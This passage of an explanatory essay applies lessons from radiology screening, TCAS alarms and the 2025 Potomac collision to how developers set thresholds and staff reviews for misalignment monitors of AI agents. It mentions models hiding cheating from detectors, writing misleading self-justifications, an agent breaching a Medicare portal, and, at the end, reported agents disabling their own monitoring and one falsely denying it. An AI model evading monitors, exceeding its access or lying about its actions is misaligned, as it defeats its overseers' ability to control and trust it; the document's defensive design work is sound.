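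*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the same effect among breast radiologists. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work, so slowly that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half of the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

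This effect is partly reasonable. When a condition is rare, the best threshold for reporting it is stricter, and people seem to adopt a stricter one without being told to. But they adjust to how often they see the condition, not to how much harm a miss would do. For someone who reviews alarms, that frequency is the share of alarms that are true. A detector that filters 100,000 transcripts down to a few hundred makes true cases more common among those a person reads, though they may still be only one in 100.

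Reviewers also tend to accept wrong advice from a computer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, if 30% of suggestions are wrong |
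|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, and only the very experienced group did slightly better. An AI system in a clinic should be wrong less often than this, but radiologists would then have more reason to trust it and might be less likely to notice its errors.

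Keeping the AI's result on file can strengthen the effect. Bernstein and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to judge the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, three of which included results presented as coming from an AI. The radiologists recommended follow-up for 80% of the healthy patients whom these results wrongly flagged, compared with 51% when they judged the same patients without seeing the results. This rose to 86% when they believed the results would stay on file, perhaps because they did not want a record of having overruled the AI. Only 12 of the X-rays had wrong results, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

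People sometimes trust the computer too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 180 radiologists in which AI predictions did not reliably improve diagnoses, while information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the predictions and their judgment as independent, although both came largely from the same image. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give a case either to a person or to the AI than to a person with AI advice. The MASAI trial is a counterexample, because its radiologists found more cancers when they could see an AI's scores.

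Frequent false alarms can make people respond slowly or not at all. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so they answered about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell which alarms are true, because someone who answers only a quarter of the alarms will then miss about three quarters of the real dangers.

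Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded to alarms more slowly when there had been more alarms requiring no action in the previous two hours. Such alarms made up 87% of the patient alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward. In a later study at the same hospital, only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action, and the median response time was about ten minutes. The studies were observational, and a busy shift could cause both more alarms and slower responses. Some nurses may also have known from the patient's condition that they could safely wait.

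### When a reviewer improves an alarm

A reviewer who can dismiss alarms saves the cost of acting on false ones but also loses some true ones. In the earlier example, a screening test raised 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. Let c_true be the share of true alarms that the reviewer upholds and c_false the share of false ones. Then, compared with acting on every alarm,

gain = 999 × (1 − c_false) × V_harmless

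loss = 90 × (1 − c_true) × V_true

The reviewer is useful if the gain exceeds the loss. Three reviewers who all dismiss 90% of the false alarms can differ greatly:

| Reviewer | False alarms dismissed | True alarms dismissed | False alarms dismissed for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds 95% of true alarms | 899 | 4.5 | 200 |
| Upholds 70% of true alarms | 899 | 27 | 33 |
| Dismisses nine alarms in ten at random | 899 | 81 | 11 |

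If dismissing a true alarm is 100 times as bad as acting on a false one, only the first reviewer does better than acting on every alarm. The second misses as many true cases as the radiologists did when cancer was rare. The third could be anyone who has no information beyond the alarm itself, and does no better than discarding alarms at random.

Five conditions follow from this calculation and the experiments:

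- The reviewer needs information that the alarm did not use, or c_true will be no higher than c_false.
- There must be enough time to use that information before the harm occurs.
- The number of alarms must be small enough for careful work.
- The reviewer's decision must have an effect, because good judgment is useless if someone else has already acted or can ignore the result.
- The reviewer must not suffer for giving either answer in good faith. A penalty for one answer moves the reviewer's threshold away from the best one.

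Petrov met the first condition and probably the second, but not the last. After the incident, investigators reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook. He believed they were looking for a scapegoat, and that rewarding him would have meant blaming the system's designers. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* says his superiors denied him promotion and reassigned him. Petrov told Libak he left the service a year later to care for his wife.

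### Staff who review misalignment alarms

Independent information is the hardest condition for an AI developer's staff to meet. If a transcript monitor flags an agent for editing a firewall's settings, staff can phone the user to find out whether they asked for the change. Staff can also check the register of planned tests, compare the agent's account with the server's logs, or find out how often the monitor has wrongly flagged this type of task. Without such sources, rereading the transcript may correct a careless mistake by the monitor but adds little else.

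The model's own explanation of its behaviour is not independent evidence, because a misaligned model, unlike a tumour, may write a convincing justification for what it did. To reduce the risk of being misled, reviewers can examine the model's actions and decide what would count as an innocent explanation before they read the model's own.

Reviewers also have little time. An agent can delete a backup in less than a second, so a person can review the deletion beforehand only if the software holds it. Transcripts may also be long, and reading 100,000 words at 250 words a minute would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. Most reviewers would read a summary or a few flagged passages instead, so much of the decision would depend on the person or software that selected what they read.

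This favours aviation's approach for the first response. Software can block a payment or a deletion without anyone's permission, and a person can later allow it or decide on a bigger step. The exception is a task that is dangerous to interrupt, such as moving a hospital's records. The developer needs to work out in advance how to stop such tasks safely.

The number of alarms is easier to control, since the developer chooses the threshold and the number of staff. Five reviewers working eight hours each have 2,400 minutes a day between them. If they receive 1,089 alarms a day, they can spend about 2.2 minutes on each, which is hardly enough to phone a user. To spend ten minutes on each, they could receive at most 240 a day. A developer who can't hire more people should choose a stricter threshold or a better confirmatory test over giving reviewers more alarms than they can properly check.

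A reviewer's authority depends on company rules, and a reviewer who has to ask the head of a product before pausing an agent can only give advice. The power to dismiss an alarm may need tighter limits than the power to pause. Suppose each reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of true alarms and wrongly upholds 10% of false ones. If two reviewers have to agree before an alarm is dismissed, and they err independently, they wrongly dismiss only 1% of true alarms but uphold 19% of false ones. That is worthwhile if upholding an alarm merely prolongs a pause, but not if it halts training for weeks. The real improvement will be smaller because two reviewers tend to make some of the same mistakes, as do two readers of one mammogram.

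Commercial pressure makes it difficult to protect reviewers from penalties. A delayed release has an obvious cost, and everyone in the company knows who caused it, whereas a wrongly dismissed alarm may never come to light. Reviewers will therefore hear about the delays they cause much more often than about the alarms they wrongly dismiss, even if nobody intends to influence them.

The earlier illustration, in which the best cutoff for restricting a model was a 9% probability of misalignment, shows how far this could move the threshold. Suppose the company bears the whole cost of restricting a harmless model, which was 100, but only a tenth of the loss of 1,000 that restricting a misaligned one prevents. From the company's point of view, the cutoff is

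100 / (100 + 100) = 50%

A reviewer who adopted the company's interests would dismiss an alarm about a model with a 40% chance of being misaligned, even though restricting the model would be better for society. The reviewer could do this without being dishonest, by asking for a little more evidence each time.

A company can reduce the pressure by having reviewers report to someone who isn't responsible for the release, and by keeping their pay independent of release dates. A bonus for every upheld alarm would bias them in the opposite direction. The company can also judge reviewers by the evidence they had at the time rather than by how the case turned out. Written reasons for each decision help others check it, but the chest X-ray experiment suggests that people become less willing to overrule a computer when they know its advice will stay on file. Reviewers therefore need assurance that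 a well-argued disagreement with the detector won't count against them.

### AI models as first reviewers

A developer can have an AI model review the alarms first and pass only some of them to people. The model doesn't tire, and if it reviews each alarm in a new conversation, earlier false alarms can't affect its judgment. Suppose it passes on 95% of the 90 true alarms and 20% of the 999 false ones. The five staff then receive about 285 alarms instead of 1,089 and can spend 8.4 minutes on each. Of the alarms they receive, 30% are true instead of 8%. Having more time and seeing true alarms more often should both improve their accuracy.

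The weakness is that four or five of the 804 alarms the model dismisses are true, and nobody sees them. If staff read a random 40 of the dismissed alarms each day, they would find a true one only about one day in five, and would need months to estimate the model's miss rate. The misses may also have something in common, especially if the first reviewer and the agent use the same underlying model. Using a different underlying model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because developers often train models on similar text.

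Staff also have to avoid deferring to the model that first reviewed the alarms they receive. The developer can hide the model's verdict and explanation until the person has recorded a judgment. This slows the review, and the person can still guess the verdict from the fact that the model passed the case on. Mixing in some dismissed cases, without marking them, makes that guess less reliable. After recording a judgment, the person can read the model's explanation and change the decision, and the developer can track how often this happens and in which direction.

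## Checking and resetting the threshold in use

Reviewers see only the cases the detector flags, and a threshold someone chose before the detector went into use determines which cases those are. That threshold can become wrong for three reasons. The cases may change, as when customers start giving agents longer tasks. The detector may change, or work differently on a new model. The consequences of an error may also change, for instance if agents that used to draft emails begin to move money.

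Staff can detect some of these changes from the number of alarms, but not others. The illustrative detector, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, raises about 1,710 alarms in 100,000 runs of which 800 involve cheating. If a new model's honest transcripts score half a standard deviation higher than the old model's, the false-positive rate rises to 3.4% and the number of alarms to about 4,080, which the staff will notice within a day. If instead the cheating transcripts score half a standard deviation lower, because the new model hides its cheating better, sensitivity falls to 78%, but the number of alarms falls by only 6%, which looks like ordinary week-to-week variation.

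### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The official investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), found that the jet's TCAS had worked as designed. About 20 seconds before the impact, TCAS announced "traffic, traffic". The pilots were turning towards the runway at about 450 feet, and they had been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS blocks these below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Wagner's presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), describes these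 limits as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts.

Below the limit, the threshold for a resolution advisory is in effect infinite, so there are no false alarms and no true ones. The NTSB says the designers chose it in view of the technology they had. The greater accuracy of ACAS X would normally justify a more lenient threshold, but its standard kept the old limits. The investigators simulated the accident with different equipment:

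| Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|
| ACAS X on the jet, same altitude limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, still no resolution advisory |
| ACAS X on the jet, resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision more than 90% lower |
| A helicopter version of ACAS X on the Black Hawk, jet's limits unchanged | Risk of a near collision more than 50% lower |

These figures describe one encounter, which the investigators simulated because it had ended in a collision. They are evidence about sensitivity, but they don't show how many extra nuisance alerts a lower limit would cause. Suppose a lower limit caused 20 unnecessary climbs a month around the airport, or 2,400 in ten years, and prevented one collision in that time. It would be worthwhile if an unnecessary climb did less than 1/2,400 of the harm of a collision. That seems likely, since a pilot who abandons a landing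 usually loses only a few minutes, but a sudden climb near a busy airport can also bring an aircraft close to others. Settling the question would require measuring the number of extra alerts instead of assuming 20.

A different limit would not have corrected the other failures. The NTSB named several causes and listed the weaknesses of the warning systems only as a contributing factor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had placed a helicopter route so close to the approach path that a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude could pass about 75 feet below a landing jet. The air traffic system relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew did not do so effectively. One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes under a high workload. The Army had not made sure its pilots understood the possible errors in their altimeter readings, and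 the helicopter was flying above the route's maximum altitude. An Army investigation released in October 2026 also found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

### Warnings before the accident

Another alarm, the conflict alert in the control tower's software, did sound. About six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. He then told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The crew replied that they had the jet in sight.

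Such alerts were common at this tower. Five had sounded in the last 18 minutes, and the NTSB cites an estimate that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts. Any of three algorithms can trigger an alert, which looks the same on the controller's screen in each case. The NTSB recommended that the alert show how serious the conflict is, which would let controllers react faster to the worst conflicts without losing the milder warnings.

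Records the FAA already held also showed the danger. Radar data showed 348 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an airplane. The FAA had not used these data to track such encounters. Another system automatically produced 874 reports of possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classed none of them as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule.

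TCAS issued about 15 resolution advisories a month within ten nautical miles of the airport. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had triggered some of these advisories, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out. But counting advisories could not reveal the danger near the runway, because TCAS issues none to aircraft descending below 900 feet.

After a near collision in almost the same place in 2013, a group at the control tower proposed moving or closing that part of the route, and it made further proposals in later years. Members of the group did not recall senior managers explaining why the FAA did not adopt these proposals.

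The investigators also found that incorrect settings had stopped the helicopter's transponder from broadcasting its position to other aircraft, probably since its installation in April 2023. The Army's check after installation missed the fault, and there were no regular checks afterwards. The fault did not contribute to the accident, because radar still tracked the helicopter and the jet could not have received the broadcast. But it shows why a detector's silence is not proof that it works.

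### Lowering the altitude limit

The FAA immediately restricted helicopter flights near the airport and removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts six weeks later. According to The Air Current, the FAA has also stopped controllers in most controlled airspace from relying on pilots to keep helicopters and airplanes apart by sight.

Changing the alarm takes much longer. *Minutes SC147 WG75 Meeting108* (2025), from RTCA, which writes the technical standards, records that a committee had until June 2026 to recommend how to improve safety at low altitude, for example by lowering the limits while keeping the rate of nuisance alerts acceptable. To help the committee, a NASA study, *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (Rorie and Sadler, 2026), asked 12 pilots about a limit of 500 feet on approach and 400 feet on departure. All 12 wanted lower limits, provided nuisance alerts did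 not increase drastically. They thought a loss of trust in the system would be a disaster.

This is weak evidence for any particular limit. Rorie and Sadler point out that none of their scenarios contained a nuisance alert, and that they had presented the study as a response to the accident. The proposed 500-foot limit would probably not have helped in this accident, because the jet was already below it, at about 450 feet, when the traffic advisory sounded.

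The pilots also warned that if an aircraft descends through any altitude limit during a resolution advisory, the advisory stops and the crew may conclude that the danger is over. They wanted the advisory to continue, and they wanted the cockpit to show more clearly when TCAS could no longer issue one. The NTSB found that many of the airline's pilots did not know the altitude below which these advisories stop. AI developers can create the same confusion if they switch off a monitor for some tasks to reduce false alarms and their dashboard then shows those tasks as having no alarms. The dashboard should show them as unmonitored.

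In replies to the NTSB published in May 2026, the FAA said it would update the standards, which may include changing the altitudes. The Air Current reports that the FAA did not yet commit to requiring ACAS X. A House bill, the House Transportation Committee's *ANS to H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act* (2026), would require airliners to carry ACAS X by the end of 2031 and give the FAA 180 days to evaluate new limits. If a new standard requires upgrades, they would be due by the end of 2033, nearly nine years after the collision. The FAA could extend the deadlines by up to two years.

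The Senate and the House passed competing bills, and on 17 November 2026 two senators announced an agreement to require equipment that shows civilian pilots where nearby aircraft are. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that Congress had not yet settled the rules for military aircraft or passed the final bill. The NTSB had recommended this equipment since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026).

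### Earlier corrections to TCAS and NORAD

The FAA's booklet on TCAS describes three earlier revisions:

| Version | Standard | What prompted it | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.04a | May 1993 | Nuisance alerts at low altitude and when aircraft levelled off | Fewer such alerts |
| 7.0 | December 1997 | Pilots who followed advisories often moved much more than the expected 300 feet, which disrupted air traffic control | Fewer advisories and smaller deviations |
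| 7.1 | June 2008 | A near collision over Japan in 2001 and the Überlingen collision in 2002 | More reversals of advisories when both aircraft climb or descend; "level off" replaces "adjust vertical speed" |

The first revision came three years after TCAS entered regular service, and the last came six years after Überlingen. Three revisions are too few to establish a pattern, but false alarms might be corrected sooner than dangerous failures because they happen every day and annoy the people who report them. A dangerous failure may happen once in several years and take much longer to analyse.

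Version 7.1 also shows that an alarm may need a clearer instruction rather than a different threshold. Some pilots who heard "adjust vertical speed" had sped up their climb or descent when they should have slowed it, and a different threshold would not have helped them.

After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, NORAD moved its testing to a separate facility so that test data could not reach the live displays. It also added error checks to outgoing messages and gave its officers a way to see what they were sending to other command posts. If it had instead required more missiles on the screen before officers held a conference, the 200 false missiles produced by the faulty chip would probably still have met the threshold, while a small real attack might not have.

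### How breast clinics discover their misses

American law requires mammography clinics to check their results regularly, a kind of check that the low-altitude limits of TCAS did not get. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a clinic needs a certificate to operate, and inspectors visit it every year. The clinic must follow up every suspicious mammogram, compare the radiologist's report with the laboratory result, and analyse the results for each radiologist at least once a year. If it learns that a woman it once examined has breast cancer, it must also review her earlier mammograms.

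That last rule reveals only the misses the clinic hears about, and a woman whose cancer appears later may go to a different hospital. National programmes such as Britain's can find more of these interval cancers by comparing screening records with cancer registries. Radiologists then re-examine the previous mammogram to judge whether the cancer was visible.

An auditor needs several measures because each is ambiguous alone. A falling recall rate can mean that radiologists have become more skilful or that they are missing more cancers. The combination usually shows which:

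| What has happened | Women recalled | Cancers found by screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold has become stricter | Fewer | Fewer | More |
| The threshold has become more lenient | More | Slightly more | Slightly fewer |
| Radiologists have become more skilful | Fewer | As many or more | As many or fewer |
| Image quality has deteriorated | As many or more | Fewer | More |
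| Cancer has become more common | Slightly more | More | More |

These measures work better for a whole programme than for one person. The ordinary screening group of the MASAI trial had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would expect about nine interval cancers, give or take three, so only a large change would stand out. A radiologist who reads 480 would expect fewer than one. British radiologists therefore also take a regular test, PERFORMS, on a set of difficult mammograms with known results.

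### A similar audit for misalignment detectors

An AI developer can test a detector in the same way by adding known cases of cheating to the transcripts it checks. If the developer adds 100 cases a week, the illustrative detector should catch about 90, give or take three. If its sensitivity has fallen to 78%, it will catch about 78, a drop too large to blame on chance. The same fall barely changed the total number of alarms.

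The seeded cases have to come from the model in use. If a new model hides its cheating better, the detector may still catch 90% of cases made with the old one. The developer can instruct the new model to cheat covertly, or train a copy of it to do so, but the resulting cases may not resemble cheating that the model starts on its own. The model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. Seeding is therefore better for detecting that a detector has deteriorated or stopped working than for estimating how much real misalignment it misses.

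Staff can look for real misses by reading transcripts that the detector did not flag, but a random sample is inefficient. Of the 98,300 unflagged transcripts in the example, 80 involve cheating, so staff who read 1,000 at random would find about one. Most missed cases score just below the threshold. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 1,000 transcripts that score within one standard deviation below the threshold would contain about nine. Some of the sample should still be random, because cheating that leaves no trace the detector can measure will score as low as honest work.

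Misses discovered later are the equivalent of interval cancers. When a customer or an outside victim reports harm, the developer can trace it back to the transcript and find out why nobody stopped the agent. If the monitor flagged it and a reviewer dismissed the alarm, the developer needs to examine how reviewers handle alarms. If the score was just below the threshold, the threshold may be too high. If no monitor was running, just as resolution advisories are switched off below 900 feet, the developer needs to extend the monitoring. The developer can trace these misses only if it has kept the transcripts and scores long enough.

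A log of dismissed alarms should record the score, the reviewer's reason and the evidence available at the time. Some months later, a second person who doesn't know the first decisions can judge a sample of these alarms, along with a few cases whose correct answer is known. If reviewers dismiss every alarm, as with the 874 reports near Washington, the known cases help show whether the alarms were harmless or the reviewers were applying the wrong test.

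The developer should also measure the error rates again whenever it releases a new model or changes the monitor. A rise in the false-positive rate is easy to detect, because going from 1% to 3.4% would add about 240 false alarms in 10,000 harmless transcripts. Before replacing a monitor, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same transcripts and read those that only one version flags. Until the new measurements are complete, it can restrict what the agents may do, much as the FAA closed the helicopter route without waiting for a new alarm.

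### Disclosure and outside audits in 2026

Some of this information is becoming public. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Such reports help other developers build test cases. Like users' public posts about incidents, they can't show how often agents misbehave, or a detector's sensitivity without the number of cases it missed.

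People affected by an incident may also hear of it late. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". After the Washington collision, the NTSB recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision or a resolution advisory, because the other aircraft may be hard to identify months later. The same argument applies to AI incidents, since the victim may hold server logs that the developer cannot see and may delete those logs before hearing of the breach.

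Outside audits are at an earlier stage. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, gives Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

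The Accord is also weaker than the law on mammography, under which a clinic needs a certificate to operate and does not choose its inspector. An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. As a safeguard, auditors could keep their own seeded cases, which the company never sees in advance, and publish how many the company's detectors caught. They could also choose which unflagged transcripts and dismissed alarms to read. If the company chooses, an audit can miss the same cases as the company's staff.

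### Who may change a threshold

People who handle false alarms have an obvious reason to want a higher threshold, and sometimes they are right. Raising the illustrative detector's threshold to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5% would produce 496 fewer false alarms in 100,000 runs, but it would also catch about 42 fewer cheats. Reviewers would notice the lighter workload on the first day and might never find out about the missed cheats. Whoever proposes the change should therefore have to state both numbers and argue that avoiding about 12 false alarms is worth missing one more cheat.

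The person who decides should not be responsible for the model's release or for the reviewers' workload. Before approving a higher threshold, that person can ask for three checks:

- The developer runs the new threshold on past confirmed cases and lists those it would have missed.
- The team shows that it has first tried to remove a common cause of false alarms, such as a legitimate firewall change that the monitor mistakes for sabotage.
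- An outside auditor receives the old and new thresholds, the reasons and the measured error rates.

A lower threshold may need to take effect faster. After an incident, the staff on duty could lower it immediately, with the change expiring after, say, two weeks unless someone justifies keeping it. Without an expiry, each incident would leave the threshold a little lower, until reviewers had too many alarms to check properly. The expiry should apply only to emergency changes, because a threshold that returned to its old value while the danger remained would be as bad as one raised for convenience.

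Proposals also need an answer. Besides the controllers who wanted to move the helicopter route, staff at the regional air traffic centre asked in 2023 for fewer arrivals per hour at the airport. The centre's manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political". A developer can make proposals to change a threshold harder to ignore by recording each one, setting a date for a written reply, and letting the auditor read the proposals and replies.

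The agents must not be able to change the settings. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two cases on 20 October 2026 in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. A developer can keep the threshold and the monitoring software on a system that the agents cannot write to, and have a separate program compare the settings with the approved ones every few minutes. Any difference should raise a separate alarm, whatever the agent says.
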